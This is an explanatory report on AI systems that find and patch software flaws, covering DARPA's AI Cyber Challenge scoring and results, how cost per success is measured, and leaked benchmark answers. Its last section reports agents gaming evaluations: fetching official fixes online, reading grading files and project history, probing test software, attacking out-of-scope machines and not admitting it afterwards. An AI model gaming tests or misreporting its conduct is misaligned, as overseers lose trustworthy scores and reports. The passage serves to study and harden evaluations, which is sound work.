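A system could earn more by bundling its findings, which meant stating which PoCs, patches or alert reports concerned the same flaw. A correct bundle was worth up to 4 points, or 7 if it included an alert report. If any link in the bundle was wrong, the team lost the points it would have gained. A system could earn 2 points for finding and proving a flaw, or 12 if it also patched the flaw and bundled the PoC with the patch.

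The organisers then multiplied the points for each job by an accuracy factor, 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of the team's submissions that were accurate. A team lost almost nothing at 90% accuracy, 6% of its points at 50%, and 41% at 20%. The organisers chose this curve to discourage spam without discouraging experiments. A maintainer would probably be less tolerant than this scoring of a tool that was wrong half the time.

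The competition tested patches more strictly than most benchmarks do. Each patch had to stop every PoC that any team had submitted for its flaw, as well as the organisers' own. This would catch some patches that block one route to a flaw but leave another open. But the test was still automatic, so the 43 accepted patches may include some bad ones.

### Which percentages are right

News reports from the day of the announcement give lower percentages than DARPA's website does now. CyberScoop, for example, reported that the systems found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%. Those figures match Carney's slides from the ceremony, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, which give a total of 70 planted flaws. The current version of DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives 63, which raises the rates to 86% and 68%.

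| Round | Planted flaws | Found | Patched | Patched as a share of found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semifinal, August 2024 | 59 | 22 (37%) | 15 (25%) | 68% |
| Final, as first announced | 70 | 54 (77%) | 43 (61%) | 80% |
| Final, as corrected | 63 | 54 (86%) | 43 (68%) | 80% |

DARPA attributes the correction only to "further review", but the other published counts suggest a reason. The slides list 53 jobs in 28 projects. Zhang and colleagues count 48 jobs in 24 projects because they leave out five jobs that had no fuzzing entry points and that the organisers didn't score. Four of those five used projects that appear nowhere else in the final, which accounts for the difference between 28 and 24. The missing seven flaws were therefore almost certainly in the five unscored jobs.

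If so, 63 is the right total for judging the systems, since no team could earn points for the other seven. But their absence makes the contest less like ordinary work, because they would have tested whether a system could manage without entry points.

The corrected announcement also misstates the patch rate. It says that the teams patched 68% "of the vulnerabilities identified", but the 43 they patched were 68% of all 63 planted flaws and 80% of the 54 that the systems found. The announcement repeats the error for the semifinal, where 15 patches were 25% of the planted flaws and 68% of those found. The share of identified flaws that were patched therefore rose from 68% to 80% between the two rounds, much less than the reported rise from 25% to 68%, and most of the progress was in finding flaws.

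Even that comparison is rough, because the organisers changed the rules as well as the flaws. In the semifinal, a system could submit a patch only for a flaw it had found itself. In the final, the organisers checked patches against every team's PoCs, so a good patch could score even if the system that wrote it had never triggered the flaw. Teams in the final also had larger budgets and more freedom to choose their machines.

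These rates combine the results of seven systems, but a company would normally run only one. Team Atlanta, the winner, had 43 accepted PoCs and 31 accepted patches. Some of these may have been for flaws that weren't planted, so its system found at most 68% of the 63 planted flaws and patched at most 49%. Trail of Bits (2025), the runner-up, reports that its system found 28 flaws (44%) and patched 19 (30%).

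### What decided the ranking

The table shows how many of each team's submissions the organisers accepted, calculated from the totals and accuracy rates in Zhang and colleagues' study. It leaves out duplicates that didn't affect accuracy.

| Team | PoCs accepted | Patches accepted | Patch accuracy | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 of 43 | 31 of 37 | 84% | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 28 of 31 | 19 of 24 | 79% | 219.4 |
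| Theori | 34 of 55 | 20 of 63 | 32% | 210.7 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 28 of 35 | 14 of 60 | 23% | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 28 of 31 | 11 of 11 | 100% | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 of 45 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 | 33% | 9.6 |

The scores are a poor guide to which system had the best techniques, because several systems broke down. The organisers released the jobs in seven phases. Trail of Bits' system, Buttercup, showed no sign of activity after the third phase, and Theori's showed none after the fourth. Team Atlanta was ahead late in the second phase, but it built most of its lead after its closest rivals had stopped. Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 PoCs for a single flaw, ran out of resources and crashed.

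Smaller faults also lost teams points. 42-b3yond-6ug had nearly as many accepted PoCs as the winner, Team Atlanta, but a bug in its patch submission component left it with three accepted patches and sixth place. Even Team Atlanta's system failed on every job involving Apache POI, a Java library for reading Office documents.

Trail of Bits took second place ahead of Theori because its submissions were more accurate. Theori earned more points before penalties but lost 16.3 for inaccurate submissions and finished 8.7 points behind. Before DARPA released the data, Trail of Bits guessed that accuracy had made the difference, and the data support that guess.

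Some patches counted as inaccurate in the patch accuracy column may have worked, because if two patches fixed the same flaw, the organisers could credit one and reject the other. Zhang and colleagues say that the bad submissions from Theori and Fuzzing Brain came in bursts on one or two jobs. They suspect that the systems were writing patches in parallel without checking well enough for duplicates. Shellphish's perfect record covers only 11 patches. Its system fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting the patch, which probably helped, but Zhang and colleagues think it may also have patched easier flaws.

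The alert reports gave the clearest test of whether a system could recognise a false alarm. Three teams, including Team Atlanta, called a report correct mainly when it matched a proof of concept (PoC) they already had. This worked well for real flaws, but a missing PoC doesn't show that a report is false, so these systems couldn't reject any of the five false alarms. Team Atlanta's system accepted two of them. Systems that used a language model to judge each report could reject false alarms. 42-b3yond-6ug's system judged 10 of the 13 reports correctly, and Shellphish's judged 9 correctly. Thirteen reports are too few to show which method is better.

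The study appeared in February 2026, and Zhang and colleagues presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August. Its authors include members of the winning team, other contestants and staff of Kudu Dynamics, which helped organise the final. They had access to the full contest database, which outsiders did not, and the teams reviewed the passages about themselves. The explanation that reliable engineering won the contest reflects well on the winner, but the study also reports a less flattering finding, that the winner's lead grew largely because its rivals' systems had stopped. The activity records support both points.

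### How much could ordinary fuzzing find?

To judge how hard the flaws were to find, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer, with no language model, on the same programs. They ran the test three times, giving the fuzzer 16 processor cores per entry point and up to six hours. It found 34 of the 63 flaws in at least one run, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java.

The fuzzer had an advantage over the contest systems because the researchers ran it only on entry points that led to a planted flaw, while a contest system might have dozens to choose from on a single job. The organisers had also deliberately made some flaws easy to find, including most of those in Wireshark, to test patching and the handling of duplicates. The result still changes what the headline figure means, because more than half of the planted flaws could be found without AI, given enough computing and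 the right entry point.

The contest systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, 8 in C and 14 in Java. By subtraction, the systems missed two that the fuzzer found, and neither found another seven. Many of the 22 could be triggered only by an input that random changes are unlikely to produce, such as a valid PDF with a form embedded in it, or text that becomes dangerous only after the program decodes it. The contest systems mostly had a language model write a script to produce such an input.

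No experiment removed the language models from the contest systems, so the study can't prove that the models were responsible for the results. The best evidence that they helped comes from Fuzzing Brain, whose system used little besides plain parallel fuzzing and proofs of concept written by language models. The system found several flaws that the fuzzer missed.

Fifteen of the 22 were in delta scans, where the system knew which lines had changed, and only seven came from searches of a whole codebase. A narrower search seems to have helped, as with the hints in BountyBench and CyberGym. The contest is therefore stronger evidence for using such systems to check new changes than to search old code.

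Some of the failures had little to do with understanding code:

- Wireshark has 47 entry points, and each one compiles to a file of 455 MB. Some systems ran out of disk space or memory. Team Atlanta's allowed 30 minutes for each patch, and building Wireshark took up most of that time.
- One flaw in systemd crashed the program only when the same input ran twice. The organisers ran each input 100 times, but systems that ran it once threw away PoCs that would have scored.
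- An integer overflow in dav1d, a video decoder, didn't trigger AddressSanitizer. Only Buttercup used the right sanitizer and found it.
- Five overflows in shadowsocks-libev, a network proxy, were in one function and differed only by line number, so some systems discarded four of them as duplicates.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that used only basic techniques, but used them reliably throughout, would have finished in the top three.

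Some of the seven flaws that both the fuzzer and the contest systems missed were hard to find for other reasons. Two in curl required an input that passed through encryption or other calculations, which the language models kept getting wrong. In PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, one entry point led to six flaws that made the program hang or run out of memory. One of them was so easy to trigger that it kept stopping the search before it could reach the others. A system could have patched that flaw and continued searching, but no team risked changing the program during a search.

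The patching results follow a similar pattern. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code and MultiRetrieval the PoCs, and between them the two agents correctly repaired 36 of the 63 flaws. The contest systems repaired 16 flaws that neither agent did, but missed nine that at least one agent repaired. For some of those nine, no contest system had found a PoC to start from.

### Real flaws found along the way

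The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 of these, 6 in C projects and 12 in Java projects, and said the teams had supplied 11 patches. All 11 were for the Java flaws, and the systems wrote three of them without a proof of concept (PoC). The developers of systemd had already found and fixed one of the C flaws independently.

Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws (10 in C and 15 in Java) in 10 projects, with patches for 12. Both the C and Java counts are higher than DARPA's, and neither source explains the increase. DARPA announced its figure while disclosure to the projects was still under way. The researchers worked from the complete database, so they had more time and data to distinguish one flaw from another.

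Woeste's *Hack to the Future* gives a third count, from OSTIF, the group that handled disclosure. OSTIF is a non-profit that organises security work for open-source projects. It brought in the security company Ada Logics, which received 27 candidate issues and reproduced all of them before anyone contacted the maintainers.

Maintainers did not consider some of these issues vulnerabilities. A file that only causes an exception in Apache POI doesn't count as a security flaw because, according to its documentation, users should expect any kind of exception when the library processes a document. OSS-Fuzz had already reported one issue, which the project hadn't yet fixed. Developers had fixed others before Ada Logics got to them, probably because the contest had given the projects new fuzzing entry points that exposed the same bugs.

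PDFBox and POI account for 13 of the 25 flaws in Zhang and colleagues' list, and many of those make the program run out of memory or stack space. An attacker could use such a flaw to take down a service, but it is usually less dangerous than one that lets the attacker read or change data. The real flaws are good evidence that the systems could find unknown bugs in widely used software, but fewer than 25 of them were serious vulnerabilities, and nobody has published the exact number.

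### The systems after the contest

All seven teams released their code, and DARPA and its partner agency ARPA-H offered another $1.4 million for putting the technology to work in important software. But *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reported in March that all seven systems were still "largely unusable" outside their original teams. The teams had built them for the contest's cloud environment, which no longer existed. Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 terabytes of storage.

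That description is too harsh for some of the systems. Chin and colleagues themselves report that three teams had released versions that run on a single machine, and that a fourth had published instructions for doing so. One of the three, Trail of Bits, advertised Buttercup as something to download and run on a laptop. Combining the best parts of different systems is harder, because each team built its system as a single unit.

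Chin and colleagues present OSS-CRS, a framework meant to solve both problems. It runs contest systems on ordinary machines, limits what each one can spend on models, and lets several work on the same project and share their findings. The team moved the winning system to OSS-CRS and first reported finding 10 previously unknown bugs in eight projects. The conference version of the paper, from August 2026, reports seven bugs in six projects.

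The framework joined the Open Source Security Foundation in April 2026. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) says that choosing among patches from several systems worked at least as well as using the best single system. Diecks still wants people to check patches before they reach maintainers.

Some of the teams have kept looking for vulnerabilities. According to Woeste, Fuzzing Brain has since reported 62 in 26 projects, of which maintainers have confirmed 43 and fixed 36. Team Atlanta has used OSS-CRS to find 25 in 16 projects, of which nine have been fixed and eight more confirmed. Confirmation by maintainers makes these numbers more convincing than a crash count, but calculating a success rate would require knowing how much code the teams searched and what they spent.

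Several members of the winning team now work at Microsoft. Georgia Tech's *Professor Kim Leads New Cybersecurity Initiative at Microsoft* describes a Microsoft research group led by Taesoo Kim, a co-author of both the contest study and the OSS-CRS paper. The group built MDASH, which scored 96% on CyberGym using GPT-5.4 and a smaller Microsoft model. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) argues that the lasting advantage comes from the system around the model. The contest supports that view for the models of 2025, when a crash or a full disk could lose a team more points than a weaker model would. It is weaker evidence for the models of late 2026, because general-purpose coding agents have become much better at the same flaws without a purpose-built system around them.

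## What cost per task counts

DARPA reported that the systems in its AI Cyber Challenge cost about $152 per successful task. The seven teams spent about $359,000 during the final and together found 54 planted flaws, which works out to about $6,600 per flaw. The cost per task is much lower for the same spending because a crash, a patch, a verdict on an alert or a bundle of these could each count as a successful task, and several teams could succeed on the same flaw.

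### Four costs from one bill

A published cost for this kind of work can be any of four things:

- cost per attempt = total spending ÷ number of runs
- cost per success = total spending, failed runs included ÷ number of tasks solved
- cost per distinct flaw = total spending ÷ number of different real flaws found
- cost per accepted fix = (total spending + cost of checking the patches) ÷ number of fixes that maintainers accept

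With one run per task, cost per success is the cost per run divided by the success rate. An agent that costs $2 a run and succeeds 10% of the time therefore costs $20 per success, the same as one that costs $10 a run and succeeds 50% of the time.

Suppose a company pays for 100 runs at $5 each and 25 produce a tested fix. The cost per attempt is $5 and the cost per success is $20. If five of the 25 repair a flaw that another run had already found, the cost per distinct flaw is $25. If an engineer then spends an hour, at $80, on each of the 20 remaining fixes and the maintainers accept 12, the total is $2,100, or $175 per accepted fix.

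Benchmarks usually supply enough information to calculate the first two costs. They can't supply the last, because no maintainer sees the patches.

### DARPA's $152

DARPA has described the $152 in three ways. In his slides, Carney calls it the cost per "task success" and counts each PoC, patch, verdict on an alert report or bundle as one. In its written announcement, DARPA calls it the average "cost per competition task". In DARPA's podcast episode *AIxCC* (2025), Kathleen Fisher, director of the agency's Information Innovation Office, says "$152 per successful task" and calls it very cheap compared with a person's time. Only the slides define a task, and none of the three sources gives the number of tasks.

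The definition in the slides allows one flaw to count many times. A team that triggered a flaw, patched it, judged an alert about it and bundled the results had four successes. If all seven teams did this, the flaw would count 28 times.

Dividing $359,000 by $152 gives about 2,360 successes, which is hard to reconcile with the contest records. The totals and accuracy rates that Zhang and colleagues published imply that the organisers accepted 203 PoCs, 99 patches, 91 bundles and about 36 verdicts. That is roughly 430 submissions, or about $835 per success. The slides list $82,000 in spending on language models. Dividing that by $152 gives about 540 successes, which is closer to 430 but still doesn't match.

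Duplicates may explain the difference. The count of 430 excludes working PoCs for flaws the same team had already demonstrated, and Lacrosse's system alone generated more than 1,200 PoCs for a single flaw. If DARPA counted such duplicates as successes, they lowered the average cost. This is an inference, since DARPA hasn't published its calculation.

The announcement's wording doesn't fit the figure either. The final had 53 jobs and seven teams, or 371 combinations of team and job, and spending averaged about $970 per combination.

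Cost per flaw found or patched is more useful to someone who wants flaws found and fixed. The teams found 54 planted flaws and patched 43, at about $6,600 per flaw found and $8,300 per flaw patched. They also found 25 real flaws and patched 12 of them, and including those lowers the figures to about $4,500 and $6,500. Dividing the total cost by the 25 real flaws alone gives about $14,400 each. That is an upper bound on the contest's cost of finding an unknown flaw in current software, because the same spending also paid for the work on planted flaws.

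### What each team paid

The totals per flaw are still higher than they would be for a company running only one system, because seven systems searched the same code and often found the same flaws. The table uses each team's own spending, as listed by Zhang and colleagues, and the team's submissions that the organisers accepted.

| Team | Total spending | Share spent on models | Cost per accepted PoC | Cost per accepted patch |
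|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $103,300 | 28% | $2,400 | $3,330 |
| Trail of Bits | $39,600 | 53% | $1,410 | $2,080 |
| Theori | $31,800 | 36% | $940 | $1,590 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | $75,400 | 16% | $2,690 | $5,390 |
| Shellphish | $57,800 | 5% | $2,060 | $5,250 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $39,800 | 3% | $970 | $13,270 |
| Lacrosse | $7,800 | 8% | $7,800 | $7,800 |

The organisers accepted only one PoC per flaw from each team, so the fourth column is close to a cost per distinct flaw. The last column is slightly less exact because one patch can repair several flaws. In shadowsocks-libev, for instance, some systems fixed all five overflows with a single patch.

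Theori's low cost per patch agrees with Carney's slides, which gave the team a "Thrifty" award for spending the least per flaw patched. Its system stopped working after the fourth of seven phases, so the figure is weak evidence of what the later jobs would have cost. The winner spent the most, which made sense because the rules gave no points for saving money. 42-b3yond-6ug's $13,270 per patch is mostly due to the bug in its submission software.

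The third column shows that model fees can greatly understate what a system costs to run. 42-b3yond-6ug spent about $1,100 on models, or $27 for each accepted PoC, and another $38,700 on cloud computers, mainly because its system relied on fuzzing. Across all seven teams, models accounted for less than a quarter of the spending. If a paper reported only model fees, Trail of Bits' system would appear to cost about 19 times as much as 42-b3yond-6ug's, although the two teams spent almost the same amount in total.

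Fuzzing without a language model also takes compute. The ordinary fuzzer that Zhang and colleagues ran for comparison used 8,906 core-hours to find 34 of the planted flaws, or about 260 core-hours per flaw, and they had already pointed it at the right entry points.

### How success changes with the budget

Most benchmarks stop a run when it reaches a budget cap, and the cap affects both the success rate and the cost per success. Shi and colleagues measured how the success rate changes with the cap in CyberGym-E2E, where the agent has to find a flaw without help, prove it and fix it. The table gives the success rate at each cap. The figure in brackets is the cap divided by the success rate, which is what each success would have cost if every run had reached the cap.

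| Cap per run | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2-Codex | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 4.7% ($21) | 4.4% ($23) | 0.4% ($250) | 2.0% ($50) |
| $2 | 11.9% ($17) | 8.1% ($25) | 2.0% ($100) | 5.5% ($36) |
| $5 | 17.4% ($29) | 14.5% ($34) | 11.0% ($45) | 10.4% ($48) |
| $10 | 22.6% ($44) | 20.7% ($48) | 19.2% ($52) | 10.6% ($94) |

The dollar figures are upper bounds, because a run ends before reaching the cap if the agent succeeds or gives up early. For Sonnet 4.5, the bound is probably far above the actual cost. Its success rate hardly changed between $5 and $10, which suggests that most of its runs had ended by $5. The bound is tighter for Opus 4.5, since more than half of its runs reached $10.

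Gemini 3 Pro's upper bound on cost per fix is lowest at the $2 cap, but that cap yields only about half as many fixes as a $10 cap. The cost of the extra fixes matters more for choosing a cap. Raising the cap from $2 to $5 adds 5.5 fixes per 100 tasks, at most $55 each. Raising it from $5 to $10 adds another 5.2, at most $96 each. Paying $96 is very little to fix a flaw in a program that opens files from strangers on millions of computers, but it may be too much for a flaw in an abandoned internal tool.

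Newer models are cheaper by this measure. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 65.9% of the expanded set of tasks with a cap of $10 per task, so the average cost per success, including spending on failed tasks, was at most about $15. Its patch also stopped the crash recorded for the task in only 22.2% of tasks, so finding and fixing that particular flaw cost at most about $45 on average.

A price cut can also raise a score under a spending cap, even if the model doesn't improve. If Anthropic had halved its prices, Opus 4.5 would have reached 19.2% with $5 instead of $10. Cost tables like this one therefore go out of date whenever a company changes its prices.

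A time limit can also lower an agent's success rate. Shi and colleagues describe diminishing returns from longer runs, which matches the results for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2-Codex but not those for Opus 4.5 without a cost cap. Opus's success rate rose from 13.9% at 30 minutes to 23.2% at 60 and 34.1% at 90, gaining slightly more in the last half-hour than in the one before. The 90-minute limit was probably still stopping runs that would have succeeded.

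Another way to spend more is to retry failed tasks. The second attempts described earlier solved about 11% of the tasks that Opus 4.5 had failed, compared with 34% of all tasks on the first attempt. If a second attempt costs as much as a first, each additional success costs about three times as much as a first-attempt success. This is expected, because the first attempt already solved the easier tasks.

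### Why more money did little for patching

A larger budget made much less difference in PatchBench, where the agent receives the crashing input and only has to write the fix. Shen and colleagues gave three agents up to $25 per task and recorded their patches after every $5 spent. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the three, rose from 59.2% at $5 to 61.5% at $15 and then stopped improving. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 rose from 56.8% to 58.2%, and OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash from 44.1% to 46.4%.

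The agents usually ended their runs before using up their budgets. Codex reached its $5 limit on only 6.6% of tasks, and a $25 limit cut off each agent on at most 1.4%. An agent that has stopped the crash tends to treat the task as finished, even when it isn't, and a larger budget doesn't change that. An agent still searching for a flaw has a reason to continue because it has found nothing yet.

Raising the cap from $5 to $15 per run added little cost because only about 14 of Codex's 213 runs had reached $5. Allowing each of those runs another $10 cost at most $140. This produced about five more correct fixes, at no more than $28 each. A team that only patches known flaws can set a generous cap without much risk to its budget.

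PatchBench also shows how the cost per success depends on the definition of success. The main tests of 11 agents cost about $6,500, or $2.80 per run. That comes to about $3.30 for each run that stopped the original PoC, or about $6.10 for each run that passed every check. Counting every run that stopped the PoC as a success therefore inflates the success rate 1.83-fold and understates the cost per success by the same factor.

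### Where the tokens go

Lu and Chen (2026) examined 200 agent runs in *Where Do the Tokens Go?* to find out what the money was spent on. They used ten CyberGym tasks and four scaffolds (Codex, OpenCode, Cybench and EnIGMA). Each scaffold attempted every task five times, once unaided and once with each of four add-ons meant to make the search more efficient. In each run, the agent had two hours and received the code, the fuzzing entry point and a short note on the input format, but no description of the flaw.

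Any crash counted as a success. As a second measure, the team checked whether the crash disappeared in the repaired version of the program. If it did, the agent had probably found the recorded flaw. The table gives the results without add-ons. Codex ran GPT-5.5, and the other three scaffolds ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Scaffold | Cost of ten tasks | Crashes | Cost per crash | Crashes gone after the fix | Cost per such crash |
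|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | $8.58 | 10 | $0.86 | 8 | $1.07 |
| Codex | $21.43 | 8 | $2.68 | 5 | $4.29 |
| EnIGMA | $21.06 | 5 | $4.21 | 5 | $4.21 |
| Cybench | $49.34 | 5 | $9.87 | 3 | $16.45 |

OpenCode and Cybench used the same model on the same tasks, but a crash cost more than 11 times as much in Cybench. With one run per task, luck could explain some of the difference in success, but it less easily explains the difference in spending. Lu and Chen suspect that Cybench and EnIGMA waste money because they cut off the older part of the agent's history when it gets too long, so the agent has to reread code. The scaffolds also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate that cause.

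In 38 of the 200 runs, there was no sign that the agent had seen the result of running a candidate proof of concept. All 38 failed, and Cybench and EnIGMA accounted for 34 of them.

Most of the cost came from reading code and reasoning about it. Agents used 43.1% of their tokens to locate and understand code, and 17.3% to reason about a suspected flaw and work out what would trigger it. The combined 60.4% is more reliable than the split between the two. A set of rules first labelled each step, which gave shares of 55.8% and 4.8%. A language model then reviewed the labels, and its review led to corrections to the rules that moved about 3,000 steps from the first category to the second but left the total nearly the same.

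Lu and Chen divided the blame for the 67 failed runs among the problems they saw in each. Reasoning about the flaw and its trigger accounted for 40.3%, while locating and understanding code, the most expensive activity, accounted for 28.4%. An agent that reads code more cheaply will cost less, but it may still fail to work out which bytes trigger the flaw.

#### Add-ons that save money and add-ons that don't

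Only 39 of the 160 runs with an add-on (24.4%) succeeded at lower cost than a successful unaided run on the same task. One reason is that the add-ons cost money themselves. Revelio, for example, uses a cheap analysis to suggest likely flaws before the main search. With Codex, it cut the main model's cost by about 39%, but the total cost still rose by 15% because of the preparation.

Codex spent more in total with Revelio, but it solved all ten tasks instead of eight, so the cost per crash fell slightly, from $2.68 to $2.48. AgentDiet, which compresses the agent's history, cut Codex's total cost by 26%, but the seven tasks that Codex solved both with and without it cost 10% more. The savings came from the other three tasks. Judging whether an add-on is worth having therefore requires counting successes as well as total spending.

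The team also built a tool that records how input reaches a suspected flaw, so the agent doesn't have to work it out again. On 20 tasks, the tool cut costs by 18.0% for Codex and 23.7% for OpenCode without lowering the success rate. Both savings are small compared with the cost gap between OpenCode and Cybench, so choosing a good scaffold probably matters more.

#### What a token costs in practice

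The 200 runs used about 777 million tokens and cost $457, or an average of 59 cents per million tokens. This is lower than a company's list price for new text because an agent resends much of the same history to the model at every step, and companies usually charge less for text they have already processed.

The average combines very different token prices. GPT-5.5 in Codex with AgentDiet cost about $1.60 per million tokens, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro in EnIGMA with CodeGraph, an add-on that maps how functions call each other, cost about $0.40. But the Codex runs used about one million tokens per task and the EnIGMA runs 14.5 million, so the EnIGMA runs cost more per task. They also produced only two crashes, at $29 per crash.

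### What a model bill leaves out

A benchmark's reported cost usually excludes the work done before the agent starts, such as choosing the software, building it, writing an entry point and making sure the tests run. For BountyBench, this preparation could take tens of hours per task. A company has to pay for the same preparation, but it can spread that cost over many later searches.

Computing costs are often missing too. Lu and Chen's totals leave out the cost of building CodeGraph's map and running the server that checked the agents' answers. DARPA's $359,000 includes computing but not the two years of work that went into the systems. The top three teams in the final won a total of $8.5 million in prizes, about 24 times the running costs.

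Benchmark costs also leave out searches of code that contains nothing to find. If only a share of codebases contains a flaw that the agent is able to find, then

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ (share of codebases with such a flaw × success rate on those codebases)

The $15 upper bound for GPT-5.4 applies only if every codebase has a flaw. If only one in 20 did, the bound would be about $300. The real cost would also be closer to the bound, because runs on codebases without a flaw would not end early with a success. DARPA's contest was more realistic on this point, since eight of its 48 scored jobs had no planted flaw and the teams paid to search those too.

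#### The cost of checking patches

Human time can cost far more than running the agent. Zhang and colleagues spent about $341 on model usage to have two agents repair the contest flaws, $119.53 for Claude Code and $221.69 for MultiRetrieval. Checking the patches that passed the automatic tests took two person-weeks.

The two agents correctly repaired 33 and 31 flaws, so the model cost per correct repair was about $5. Checking took two person-weeks, or about 80 hours. At an assumed $50 an hour, which is low for a security specialist, that time would cost $4,000 and bring the total to about $68 per correct repair, including the model cost.

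A maintainer might work faster than these reviewers. Two people checked each patch independently, for a research paper, in projects they didn't maintain. But the 80 hours don't include testing or releasing a fix.

When checking costs this much more than the model, cheaper models save very little. Halving the $341 bill would cut the cost of each correct repair by less than $3. Better patches would save more. About 58% of the repairs that passed the automatic tests were correct. If 80% had been correct, as with the best agent in Team Atlanta's 2026 tests, each correct repair would have cost about $49 with the same amount of checking. In 1Password's study, an engineer would have had to examine about four patches to find one clean fix.

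### Why bug bounties are a poor comparison

DARPA compared its figure of $152 per task with bug bounties, which it said range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and concluded that the contest systems worked for a fraction of the usual cost. But a bounty pays for a confirmed flaw, while the $152 could pay for a verdict on someone else's alert. The closest measure to a bounty is the cost per flaw found, which ranged from $940 to $7,800 among the contest teams. Those amounts fall within DARPA's range for bounties, though they are much less than a six-figure payment for a severe flaw.

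BountyBench uses bounties to value an agent's work. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o3 in Codex CLI found five flaws worth $3,720 in bounties and repaired 36 worth $14,152. The smaller o4-mini also repaired 36, worth $14,422. Bounty values have an advantage over a plain success rate because a company cared enough about each flaw to pay for it.

But the dollar totals depend heavily on a few flaws with large bounties. The bounties range from $10 to $30,485, and the largest is more than eight times the total for everything o3 found. An agent that found only that one flaw would have a 2.5% success rate and the highest dollar total in the detection test.

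A bounty also doesn't show what it cost to find the flaw. The company pays the same amount whether the finder spent an afternoon or a month, and it pays nothing to people who searched and found nothing, so the bounty leaves out the cost of their time. A company that runs an agent has to pay for every failed search.

The bounty also excludes the company's own work. According to Zhang and colleagues, sorting out a single report can take several messages over weeks or months. An agent that supplies a working PoC could save some of that time. An agent that sends plausible but false reports would add work, and the company would pay for both the run and the engineer who has to reject the result.

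## Memorised fixes and leaked answers

Most of the flaws in these benchmarks are public, and so are the developers' fixes, so an agent can pass a task by remembering the answer or looking it up. Researchers call this contamination. The answer may be in the model's training data, on the web, in the project's later history or in the files used to run the test.

Two studies give seemingly conflicting evidence about how much training data matters, and neither is conclusive. Shen and colleagues found that about 25% of agents' fixes on SEC-bench closely resembled the developers' own, but agents can produce similar fixes without having memorised them. Shi and colleagues found no significant difference in success between flaws disclosed before and after each model's training cutoff, the date when its training data ends, but their comparison included too few recent flaws to rule out a large effect.

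### Looking up the answer

An agent that looks up an answer leaves a record of doing so. Le and colleagues gave Claude Code a flaw in xz, a Go package for compressed files, and left its web tools on, which is the default setting. After reading the bug report, the agent made four web requests, the last of which fetched the official fix. It then wrote a similar patch, which stopped the PoC and passed the developers' new test. Stricter marking can't catch this kind of cheating, because a copied fix is usually correct.

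CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, found similar cases in its logs in late 2025. Some came from Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from past hacking contests in which the player must find a secret string. OpenAI's GPT-5 got the string from walkthroughs on the web in three runs, and o3 did so in one. CAISI points out that models can look up answers even when a benchmark is newer than they are, so choosing recent flaws doesn't prevent it. In 1Password's study of recent flaws, some agents appeared to consult the official fixes.

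An agent that can run commands can download web pages even when its web-search tool is turned off. Blocking all network access prevents this, but also stops the agent from installing software it may need. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline, but lets agents in security tests install packages and visit approved sites. Installing packages can also leak an answer. In one of CAISI's coding tests, o3 could install the latest version of the library it was meant to repair and read the corrected code.

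An agent can also find the fix in a project's history. Developers normally store code with a record of every change, and if researchers go back to an old version without deleting the later changes, the agent can retrieve the fix with a single command. Le and colleagues surveyed 13 benchmarks and datasets and found that several keep the full history, including SEC-bench and ARVO, the source of PatchBench's flaws.

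The best measurements of this effect come from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of ordinary programming tasks. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that removing the later history lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.5% to 50.6%. GPT-5.4 lost 3.3 points, and several other models' scores hardly changed. A leak can therefore change the models' ranking as well as their scores.

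In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) searched the records of successful runs on the same benchmark for deliberate shortcuts that affected the grade. The most prominent was finding the reference solution in the project's history. On 49 matched tasks, the share with such a shortcut rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5. It was 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 11% for Fable 5.1 and zero for GPT-6 Astra. The test conditions varied, so the differences can't be attributed to the models alone. Still, Fable 5 took a shortcut on 67% of the tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed, so the drop between those two models isn't just a result of comparing different tasks.

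In their own tests, Le and colleagues delete the version history and start a new one containing only the flawed version. This removes older changes that a real developer could consult. In one experiment they left the history in place for a flaw in bluemonday, a Go library that removes dangerous code from web pages. The bug report mentioned an earlier, related bug, so the agent looked up how the developers had fixed that one and reused the approach. Le and colleagues count this as a leak, but say that a developer would have done the same. Deleting only the changes made after the flawed version would make the test more realistic.

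Researchers sometimes leave the answer among the test files. Le and colleagues recreated a mistake from an early version of their own setup, in which the agent could open the folder used for marking. Given a crash in PHP's debugger, the agent spent its first six actions in that folder, found the official patch and made identical edits. This kind of error affected about 5% of cases in a full run. CAISI found that agents had discovered the secret string in a Cybench configuration file. Researchers can fix this problem by keeping the marking files in a separate environment and giving the agent only the intended inputs.

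Luo and colleagues describe a leak whose repair blocked the recorded shortcut but left the same information available by another path. After each repair, they now replay the old shortcut, run the agent again and check any new successes against the original standard.

Instructing agents not to cheat helps less. CyberGym-E2E's instructions say that using the network is cheating and will invalidate the agent's answer, but such a rule needs enforcing. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model examined tried to cheat in some of AISI's security tests. The models searched for solutions online, probed the test software and attacked machines outside the task. When asked afterwards, they didn't reliably admit it. AISI therefore has people read the records of its published evaluations, which slows the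 work down.

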